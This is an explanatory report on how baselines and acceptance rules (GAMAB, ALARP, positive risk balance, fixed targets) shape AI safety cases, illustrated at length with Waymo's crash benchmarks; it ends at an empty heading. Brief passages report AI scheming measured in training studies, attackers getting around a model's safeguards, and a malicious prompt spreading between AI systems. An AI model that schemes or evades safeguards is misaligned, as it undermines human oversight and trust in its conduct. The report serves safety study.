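# Choosing the Comparison Baseline When Arguing That an AI Deployment Is Safe Enough

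## How a baseline can decide a safety argument

When a company or regulator argues that an AI system is safe enough to use, the argument usually rests on a comparison. For example, the company might argue that the system makes fewer mistakes than the people who do the work now, or that it adds little to the danger existing software already poses. The baseline is the situation the system is compared with, and the same system can look safe enough against one baseline but not another.

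Such arguments increasingly take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the document into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions of use for which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims, and the evidence, such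 as test results and expert reviews, supports those claims.

The objectives of a safety argument usually introduce its baseline, though some objectives contain no comparison. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an advanced AI system in which it is unacceptable for the yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be one in ten million or more. They also give an example of a comparative objective, common for driverless cars, that the car must be at least as safe as a human driver.

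### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance and size of harm from a system, with no comparison made. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports one such limit from aviation, where American guidance holds that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines an AI safety case as requiring the estimated probability that the system causes a catastrophe during a set period of operation to be below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

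Marginal risk is the risk a deployment adds to, or takes from, a stated baseline. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a method for assessing AI systems that replace existing processes, write it as a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the new system − risk under the baseline

A positive result means added risk, and a negative result means reduced risk. Risk in this formula has several dimensions, including safety, fairness, privacy and security, so a new system can be better on one and worse on another. Chen and colleagues call one system better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise they call the two incomparable.

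The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as the extent to which a model "counterfactually increases risk" beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. The counterfactual is what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. Koessler and colleagues borrow a test from law, which asks whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. Some absolute limits also rely on a counterfactual. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe against an AI system only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement, so even their 0.1% limit depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the system.

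People also express marginal risk as a ratio, dividing the risk with the system by the risk under the baseline. A ratio of 0.6 means 40% less harm. Ratios are easy to quote, but they don't show how much harm is involved. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If, to use invented numbers, heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill 20, a 5% rise means 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks and one more from sharks, though the ratio is 1.05 in both cases. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated as an amount, not a percentage.

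Subtraction also leaves out the size of the baseline. "Twenty fewer errors" could mean a fall from 50 to 30 or from 10,000 to 9,980, and a reader would probably want to know which. When the baseline risk is zero, the ratio is undefined and the difference equals the absolute risk. This matters for harms that AI would make possible for the first time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its baselines from how often harmful events have occurred without language models, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

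### Five candidate baselines

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that older safety-critical industries mostly apply fixed criteria within a stable baseline. AI developers, by contrast, use several baselines, five of which come up repeatedly. Two of the five are kinds of incumbent, meaning the person, process or software that the AI system would replace.

- Human workers. Evaluators ask whether the AI system causes more or less harm than the people who do the same task now.
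- Existing software or processes. The incumbent here may be an older program, a set of written rules, or a routine that mixes people and machines.
- An earlier or rival AI model. A developer compares a new model with its own previous version or with a competitor's product.
- A world without AI. Evaluators ask what people could do with older tools such as search engines. In practice this often means a world with only the AI models available at some past date, such as 2023.
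- No deployment. Everything else stays as it is, including all the other AI systems in use, and only this one is absent.

The last of these comes closest to the counterfactual, but it is not always a separate baseline. If a company shelves its new agent and its staff keep doing the work, "no deployment" and "human workers" describe the same situation. They differ when nobody would do the work.

Using a world without AI as the baseline addresses a different question. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined the marginal risk of models whose weights anyone can download, meaning how much they add to the risk of misuse relative to earlier technologies. It found that existing research was insufficient to determine this.

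### Why a comparison is often easier than a total

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for estimating their absolute probability. Evaluators can still meaningfully compare two systems when the probability of catastrophe is uncertain for both.

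The difficulty extends beyond catastrophes. To count a system's errors, an evaluator needs to know the right answers, and Chen and colleagues describe four reasons these can be missing. Some are unknowable, such as what a detained defendant would have done on bail. Some arrive late, as when fraud by an approved supplier surfaces years later. Some take too much expert time, since three experts spending five hours each might judge one research paper very reliably, but no conference could arrange that for every submission. Others are missing because organizations may resist tracking how accurate or fair their own reviewers are.

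Their case study shows how to compare a new arrangement with the old one when no record shows which past scores were correct. Two people score each application to an organization, and a third steps in if the two scores differ too widely. The organization proposes to replace one of the first two scorers with a language model. Evaluators can run both arrangements on identical applications and measure, for example, how far the scorers agree and how steady their scores remain when the wording changes. These measures are proxies for correctness, because a scorer can be perfectly steady and still be wrong.

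A baseline also helps when an audit catches only an unknown fraction *d* of serious errors. If the AI system makes *A* errors and the baseline makes *B*, the audit finds *dA* and *dB*, and *d* cancels out of the ratio. If *d* is one fifth, 100 and 200 actual errors appear as 20 and 40. The ratio is still a half, although the difference has shrunk from 100 to 20. This works only if the audit catches the same fraction of errors for both. It may catch more of an AI agent's errors if the agent logs every step, while a human office might discover similar errors only when a customer complains.

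That condition often fails, because incumbents tend to be poorly measured. Chen and colleagues note that organizations usually accept an existing process because it has not yet failed badly or because they have nothing better, and seldom quantify its risks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that many of the human and automated systems used as baselines never went through formal certification. The argument then becomes "no worse than baseline", which they think weakens the deductive basis of a safety case. A regulator can learn something from a favorable comparison with an untested incumbent, but not whether the incumbent was acceptable.

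### An invented example: the refund agent

This case and its numbers are invented. An AI agent handles a million refund requests a year for a large retailer and makes 30 serious errors, each harming one customer. Staff doing the same work would make 50. The retailer's old software has 10 such errors on record. A rival company's agent makes 60. A contract sets a fixed cap of 10. If the requests went unhandled, there would be no errors, but the delay would harm 80 people.

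Suppose the agent passes whenever it causes no more harm than the figure it is held against.

| Comparison | Harm per year | Agent's difference | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 | −20 | 0.6 | Pass |
| Old software | 10 on record | +20 | 3 | Fail |
| Rival agent | 60 | −30 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Requests unhandled, errors only | 0 | +30 | None | Fail |
| Requests unhandled, delay included | 80 | −50 | 0.375 | Pass |
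| Fixed cap (no baseline) | 10 | +20 | 3 | Fail |

Every row describes the same agent. A sales team could truthfully report that the agent makes 40% fewer serious errors than staff and half as many as the leading rival, while a critic could truthfully report that it makes three times as many as the software it replaces.

Some of these verdicts are more reliable than others. The old software's 10 errors are only the recorded ones. If the log caught only one in five, the true figure is 50, and the agent passes that comparison instead of failing it. The two rows for unhandled requests differ only in whether delay counts as harm, and leaving it out makes doing nothing look harmless. Both rows also assume that the retailer would leave a million customers waiting. If it would assign staff to the requests instead, the counterfactual is 50 errors, and the 80 people harmed by delay are no longer relevant.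 A world without AI adds no new number, because the retailer would fall back on staff, which the agent beats, or on the old software, which it loses to.

The cap differs because it limits absolute risk. The agent, the staff and the rival all exceed it, while the old software's recorded figure meets it exactly. If a regulator enforced the cap after the retailer had retired that software, nobody would be permitted to handle refunds, and 80 people would be worse off. Formal acceptance rules in safety engineering try to deal with such conflicts.

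### Four choices inside a baseline

A baseline such as "better than staff" leaves four choices open: who or what evaluators compare the AI with, under which conditions, per what unit they count harm, and at what date they fix the baseline. Each choice can reverse a verdict in the refund example if we add a few more invented numbers.

The figure of 50 errors per million requests is an average across the whole staff. If the experienced half make 25 and the new recruits make 75, the agent's 30 is better than the average but worse than the experienced employees' rate. A retailer that would otherwise assign only experienced staff has the wrong baseline in its table.

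The conditions each system worked under matter as much. The old software may have handled only the 200,000 simplest requests each year and passed the rest to a person. In that case, its 10 errors amount to 50 per million requests, and those requests were easier than the agent's. A fair test would give both systems the same requests.

The unit is less obvious. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the period and the territory covered both affect how strict a limit is. For example, a 12-month window would suit a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. For the refund agent, whether errors are counted per request or per year could decide the argument. If quick refunds attract twice as many requests, the agent still makes 30 errors per million requests,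 but 60 errors a year. It remains safer than staff per request, but it makes more errors a year than the 50 staff made before it was deployed.

The baseline's date also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, contrasts a baseline fixed at a point in time, such as 2023, with one that moves as new models come out. With a moving baseline, small increases in risk can compound. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the retailer accepts any new agent that makes at most 10% more errors than the one before. The error count could rise from 30 to 53 by the sixth replacement, more than the staff made, even though every replacement passed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore asks companies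 or regulators to settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk.

Keeping the baseline at a fixed date also has a drawback. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and an old baseline gradually stops describing anything a decision-maker could choose. By the time of the sixth agent, the staff who made 50 errors a year may have left, so the retailer could not go back to them.

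## Acceptance rules from safety engineering and their use in AI safety cases

Regulators of railways, aircraft and nuclear plants usually decide how they will judge a system before they see the evidence. They set an acceptance criterion, a rule for how much absolute or relative risk is tolerable. A developer bound by such a rule cannot choose the most favorable baseline after seeing the results. Five of these rules appear repeatedly in work on AI safety, and four of them include a baseline.

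| Rule | The system passes if | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Its risk is no higher than the existing system's | The existing system |
| Positive risk balance | Its risk is lower than that of people doing the task | People |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | It adds at most 1 death per 100,000 users a year | The natural death rate of older children |
| ALARP | Any further safeguard would cost grossly more than it gains | The same system with one more safeguard |
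| Fixed target | Its failure rate is below a set number, such as one per billion flight-hours | None |

### Comparing with the existing system

GAMAB is short for the French phrase *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". As a formula:

risk of the new system ≤ risk of the existing system

*A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) explains how European railways use GAMAB. Under rules dating from 2009, a railway that makes a significant change can follow established codes of practice or compare the new system with an equivalent reference system under GAMAB. If it can do neither, it must estimate the risk explicitly.

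The word "globally" means that gains in one place can offset losses in another. Suppose a new signalling system causes two more injuries a year on platforms but prevents three equally serious injuries on trains. It passes because the total number of injuries falls by one. Chen and colleagues require a better system to be no worse on any dimension, so they would not call this one better if evaluators counted platform and train injuries separately.

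A total can also hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that guards against this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The template requires the developer to show, among other things, that no group bears the risks of an AI system without sharing in its benefits.

Accounts of GAMAB differ on how safe a new system must be. Under the French wording, it is enough to be as safe as existing systems, but *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the rule as requiring a new system to be safer than existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it as requiring no more risk than the existing state of the art, which can be a much tougher baseline than the equipment in use. A railway with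 fifty-year-old signals could replace them with safer ones and still not match the signals that neighbouring railways installed last year.

When people currently do the work, there is no older machine to compare against, so positive risk balance compares the new system with people. Under this rule, a driverless car passes if it statistically performs better than human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports growing interest in the rule for driverless cars and links it to a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations. Human drivers' performance is also the baseline in the UN and EU regulations that *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines.

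To estimate the risk, engineers add up the situations a car may meet on the road:

risk = sum over all situations of (how often it occurs × chance of a crash × severity of the crash)

This total can also improve while some situations become more dangerous. In an invented example, human drivers injure 10 people on motorways and 10 at junctions, while driverless cars covering the same distance injure 2 on motorways and 15 at junctions. The driverless cars pass with 17 injuries against 20, although junctions have become more dangerous.

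### Caps on individual risk and the cost of further safety

Minimum endogenous mortality compares the new risk with the risk of dying from natural causes. Engineers take the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, which is around 2 in 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add only a small part of that. For railway passengers, Bianco and colleagues, who work at Swiss Federal Railways, use a twentieth:

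limit = 1/20 × 2/10,000 = 1/100,000 per person per year

They allow train drivers ten times as much risk, 1 in 10,000, because a driver can do more to prevent an accident than a commuter can. This figure is based on typical workplace accidents. If the estimated risk to an individual exceeds the limit, the railway must reduce it whatever the cost.

This cap limits each individual's risk but not the total number of deaths. A product with 100 million users could kill 1,000 of them a year without exceeding the passenger limit. By contrast, Buhl and colleagues set their one-in-ten-million limit for single events that cause that many deaths.

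To deal with total harm, the Swiss engineers add a second step, ALARP, which stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer working under ALARP keeps adding safeguards until the next one costs too much for what it achieves:

add the safeguard unless its cost > *d* × the value of the harm it prevents

ALARP underpins safety regulation in Britain. Feakins and colleagues explain that a measure can be rejected there only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, so *d* is greater than 1. The Swiss engineers in effect set *d* at 1, rejecting a measure whenever its cost exceeds its benefit.

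ALARP usually applies only within a range of risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

Comparing a safeguard's benefit with its cost requires putting a price on deaths. Bianco and colleagues use the amount society is willing to pay to prevent one. They multiply this value by a factor for the public's aversion to large accidents, equal to 0.8 times the square root of the severity. An accident that kills 25 people gets a factor of 4 and counts as 100 deaths, while 25 accidents that kill one person each get a factor of 0.8 and count as 20 in total. They acknowledge that this adjustment is controversial. It would matter even more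 in AI safety cases about single events that kill thousands of people, because the factor reaches 80 at 10,000 deaths.

Fixed targets avoid these choices. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit doesn't depend on how safe the previous aircraft was or how much the next improvement would cost.

### One AI system under two rules

A medical example from Habli and colleagues shows how two of these rules can lead to different conclusions. An AI system recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure, or an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians made such changes in 3% of the recorded cases, while the first version of the AI system would have recommended them in 35% of the same cases. The engineers then modified the training process to penalize large dose changes, and the system's rate fell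 to 8%.

Under GAMAB, with the clinicians as the existing system, the improved version still fails because its 8% rate is higher than their 3%. Under ALARP, the clinicians' rate is irrelevant, and the verdict depends on what a further reduction would cost. Habli and colleagues give no costs, so suppose the hospital tolerates rates up to 10%, and the only remaining improvement would cost £5 million and prevent harm valued at £100,000. The system would then pass, because the improvement would cost 50 times its benefit.

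The AI system could also pass GAMAB but fail ALARP. It would pass GAMAB if it made large changes in only 2% of cases. But if a £10,000 software update could prevent another £50,000 worth of harm, the system would fail ALARP until the hospital installed the update.

The dose figures are only a proxy for harm, because some large changes may have been right for the patient. They also compare what the AI system recommended with what clinicians did, so a hospital where doctors check each recommendation might see a rate of large changes below 8%.

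### Where the baseline enters a safety case

Another example from Habli and colleagues can illustrate the parts of a safety case. A neural network on a satellite looks for wildfires and alerts a ground station, which forwards the alert to the authorities.

1. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
2. The context describes the satellite, the region it watches and the services that respond to its alerts.
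3. The acceptance criteria turn "sufficiently safe" into numbers. The system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and detect 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures. It must also raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month.
4. The sub-claims address two hazards. Emergency services might miss a real fire, or they might send crews to a fire that does not exist.
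5. The evidence, such as tests on images of known fires, supports each sub-claim.

Only the limit on false alarms includes a baseline. A system that finds 95% of fires therefore meets the detection target even if the current service finds 98%, and one that finds 94% misses it even if the current service finds 80%.

When a criterion includes a baseline, the context and evidence have to match it. The figure of 52 is an average, and a dry month may well produce more false alarms than a wet one, so evaluators would have to run both services over the same region in the same months. A comparative criterion therefore requires measuring two systems instead of the one that a fixed target requires.

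For comparisons like this, Lee and colleagues suggest non-inferiority testing, a statistical method for showing that one thing is not appreciably worse than another. Evaluators choose in advance how much worse the new system may be, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference stays below that margin. Suppose they allow five extra false alarms a month and estimate that the new system raises one extra. With that same estimate, the system passes if the 95% interval runs from 2 fewer to 4 more, but fails if it runs from 6 fewer to 8 more, because 8 exceeds the margin of five.

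If two systems are equally good, a margin of zero is almost impossible to meet, because no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal. In practice, a requirement that a system be "at least as good" as another therefore becomes a requirement that it be "not much worse".

### How AI safety cases define "safe enough"

Much of the current work on safety cases for advanced AI builds on two papers from 2024, neither of which uses a baseline in its main definition or example. In their introduction, Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as a rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm", without saying how unlikely or how much harm. They later narrow the subject to catastrophes, suggesting a scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and their 0.1% example applies to these. They recommend lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation,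 but leave companies and regulators to set the limits.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of safety argument, one of which uses a human baseline. Developers can argue that an AI system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls prevent it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy. They can also defer to other AI systems that vouch for its safety, but then they must show that these AI advisors are at least as reliable as human decision-makers. This comparison helps a regulator decide whether to trust the evidence, but not how much risk to accept.

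Buhl and colleagues make comparison one of three standard options, which they adapt from European railway rules. A developer can argue from guidelines, from a comparison with another system or from a direct estimate of risk. Their own sketch uses a fixed limit, the one-in-ten-million figure, as an illustration. They treat "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as equivalent, so neither phrase means much until someone, normally a regulator, supplies a number or a baseline. If the developer chooses the objective instead, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess that choice.

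For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues' template starts from the claim that the model's capabilities do not cause "unacceptable outcomes", a term the developer must define. Habli and colleagues define it themselves for wildfires, but not for general-purpose models. Their example of evidence for such a model is a government evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found that attackers could sometimes get around its safeguards. They do not specify how often this would have to happen to be unacceptable.

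Feakins and colleagues made the most direct criticism of this literature in March 2026. They argue that Clymer, Buhl and those who followed them borrowed the term "safety case" but too little of the engineering practice behind it. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. According to the critique, AI developers instead argue that a model is safe because they found no serious problem just before releasing it.

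Feakins and colleagues want developers to use ALARP and to decide explicitly whether to accept the residual risk (what remains after all the safeguards). As an example of risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Extra training reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. The baseline is the same model before that training. The comparison shows a large improvement, but a regulator would still need another rule to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

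ALARP is also hard to apply to the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction would appear to be infinite, so that even a negligible chance of it would dominate any risk assessment, and they suggest ALARP as a remedy. But if the severity is infinite, so is the value of any safeguard that makes extinction less likely. No cost would then be disproportionate, and developers would have to keep adding safeguards forever. ALARP can only work here if regulators put a finite value on the catastrophe or choose a probability low enough to ignore.

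The critique partly shares the problem it describes. The top claim in its own sample safety case is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no number or baseline. Company policies can be equally vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one for referring to "acceptable levels" without defining them.

Other arguments have a baseline but lack a standard. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a developer considers a new language model safe because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. This reasoning works only if those models are themselves safe enough for the intended use.

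### Whether "as good as now" is good enough

GAMAB can perpetuate a bad status quo. If a hospital's current process harms one patient in a hundred, an AI system that also harms one in a hundred passes without anyone having to consider whether that rate is tolerable.

European railway rules require a reference system to have already proved acceptably safe in use and to still qualify for approval today. GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good as the present one, which is reasonable when the present one has passed a test of its own. Many of the people and programs that AI would replace have never passed one, so AI developers who adopt GAMAB may be using the comparison without the condition that makes it safe.

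Regulators can also tighten the baseline as systems improve. In the refund example, once an agent has cut serious errors from 50 to 30, a regulator could require the next agent to make no more than 30. Adding ALARP would also help, because the hospital's AI system would then have to adopt any cheap safeguard even though it already matched the old process.

Defenders of comparison reply that the alternative is worse, because nobody can verify an absolute target for a rare catastrophe. Some arithmetic supports them. If failures occur at a constant rate, evaluators who want 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit need a failure-free record about three times as long as the average gap between failures at that limit:

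failure-free time needed ≈ 3 / limit

For the aviation limit, this means 3 billion flight-hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The 0.1% limit of Clymer and colleagues would take about 3,000 deployment periods without a catastrophe, and the one-in-ten-million limit of Buhl and colleagues would take about 30 million years.

Aircraft engineers calculate crash rates that are too low to measure directly, using failure rates for individual parts that they can test in a reasonable time. If a plane crashes only when three independent parts fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the combined rate is one crash in a billion hours. The calculation depends on the parts failing independently, which AI developers would find hard to show. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and Clymer and colleagues describe how a single malicious prompt might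 spread from one AI system to another. Absolute targets are therefore harder to verify for AI than for aircraft.

Comparing the AI system with the one it replaces doesn't solve the problem either. If neither has ever caused a catastrophe, the AI system appears to pass GAMAB whatever the true risks are, and a longer record would take as many years to collect as before. Evaluators can check a comparison directly for errors in refunds, doses or driving, where failures are common enough to count. For rare catastrophes, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, whether the claim is "below 0.1%" or "no worse than the existing system".

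## Building a human crash rate to compare with driverless cars

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems whose safety evaluators can compare with a long record of human performance. American police have logged crashes for decades, and the robotaxi company Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. But no agency publishes a human crash rate that is directly comparable to Waymo's, so researchers have to construct one, called a human benchmark, from records that police and highway agencies keep for other purposes.

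Waymo's safety researchers built the benchmarks behind most of the figures below. *Benchmarks for Retrospective ADS Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) presents the first set, derived from police reports ("ADS" stands for automated driving system).

### Counting vehicles and miles

The basic formula is simple:

human crash rate = vehicles involved in crashes ÷ miles driven

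The numerator of the human crash rate counts vehicles rather than crashes because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. Waymo's safety hub, a web page where the company publishes its crash data, gives the rates as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company records every crash that one of its cars is in, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make a robotaxi exactly as safe as a human driver appear to crash almost twice as often.

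Waymo also excludes some of its own crashes, which lowers its crash rate. It leaves out crashes where nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

Human mileage is harder to check than crash counts because highway agencies have to estimate it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reports that the official estimate of human mileage outside freeways in the San Francisco area jumped 29% in 2024. The human crash rate there fell from 2.72 to 2.03 per million miles. In Phoenix, the mileage estimate dropped 18% and the crash rate rose, although the number of crashes barely changed. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in how states report. They found that it made little difference to their overall result,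 but it matters for a single city. If San Francisco's estimated human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's crash rate there in 2024 would have been 46% below the human rate instead of 31%.

### Matching the roads and places

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the period these studies cover, so researchers exclude freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. This raises the human rate, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human crashes happened on freeways. If freeways carried 40% of the miles (an invented figure), excluding them would leave 78% of the crashes on 60% of the miles, raising the human rate by 30%. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since built separate freeway benchmarks in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

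Matching by vehicle type probably changes the human crash rate much less. Waymo limits its benchmark to passenger vehicles. Teoh and colleagues include every type, reasoning that passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.

Matching the human benchmark to the city can shift the result in either direction. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 vehicles per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with a rate of 3 would look more dangerous than human drivers in Phoenix and safer than them in San Francisco, and a national average would be the wrong benchmark for both cities.

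Crash rates also vary within a city, and robotaxis tend to drive in dense districts, where there are more passengers and more crashes. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this by weighting the human crash rate of each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers in a city have 10 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If residents drive 20% of their miles downtown, their average is 3.6. If robotaxis drive 70% of theirs downtown, the weighted benchmark is 7.6. A robotaxi crash rate of 3 is 17% below the residents' average and 61% below the weighted benchmark.

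The weighted figure is fairer because it describes the streets where the robotaxi actually drives, but it doesn't account for time of day or speed. Crash rates are higher late at night, and the mileage data Waymo uses for the adjustment are annual averages. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates their advantage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a new source of mileage data to address this in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Speed may bias the comparison in the robotaxis' favor. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analyzed happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. A car that stays on slow streets should have fewer severe crashes regardless of how well it drives, but Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage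 by speed limit.

### Crashes that people never report

Human and driverless crash data differ most in what counts as a crash. People generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even then, often to protect their insurance premiums. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to a federal estimate, and the share is higher for crashes that only damage property.

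Robotaxi companies work under a much stricter rule, the federal Standing General Order. Until June 2025, it required them to report any physical contact, even slight contact. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo has no reliable human figure to compare with this because people seldom report such bumps.

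Estimates of how often people have minor crashes vary widely. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists three figures for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, from different sources: 15.5, 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles. The highest is more than three times the lowest, so a robotaxi with a crash rate between them could look better or worse than a human driver, depending on which figure is used.

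One remedy is to increase the human count. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the police see only 68% of them, and dividing by 0.68 gives the true number:

corrected human rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47 × reported rate

Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for all injury crashes. The correction favors the robotaxis and relies on a national estimate that may not fit every city. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury. People probably fail to report some of those crashes too, so these benchmarks are more likely too low than too high.

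Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the robotaxi count. They started with 1,692 federal reports filed by all companies between 2021 and 2024, and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then dropped those that were not really crashes, that happened off public roads, or in which a person was driving, which left 736. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person driving an ordinary car would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%.

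That judgment largely determines the result. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported contact | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
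| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% fewer |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row and call it conservative because it includes the doubtful cases. As a check, they looked for mentions of the police in the federal reports and found them for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. Although 16% is a small share, the rest is such a large group that it amounts to about 90 crashes. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, adding those crashes would reduce Waymo's advantage from 68% to about 44%. This is probably too harsh, since police may well attend a minor bump because it involves a robotaxi. Waymo comes out ahead either way, but the size of its advantage depends on how three researchers read short and often partly redacted descriptions.

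### Waymo's own results

Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares each with a human benchmark built from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo's cars were in 79% fewer injury crashes than expected from the benchmark, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo repeated the 79% figure to Claims Journal (2026) when the IIHS study came out.

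The safety hub applies the same method to a longer record, which had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
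| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human benchmark for injury crashes falls from 3.77 to 2.56, but Waymo still has 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

The advantage varies by crash type. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicted 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169. The IIHS data suggest this is because a robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over the driver behind. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that second difference could be due to chance.

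Robotaxis have fewer injury crashes partly because they often travel empty, with no one inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

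### Why the two sets of figures differ

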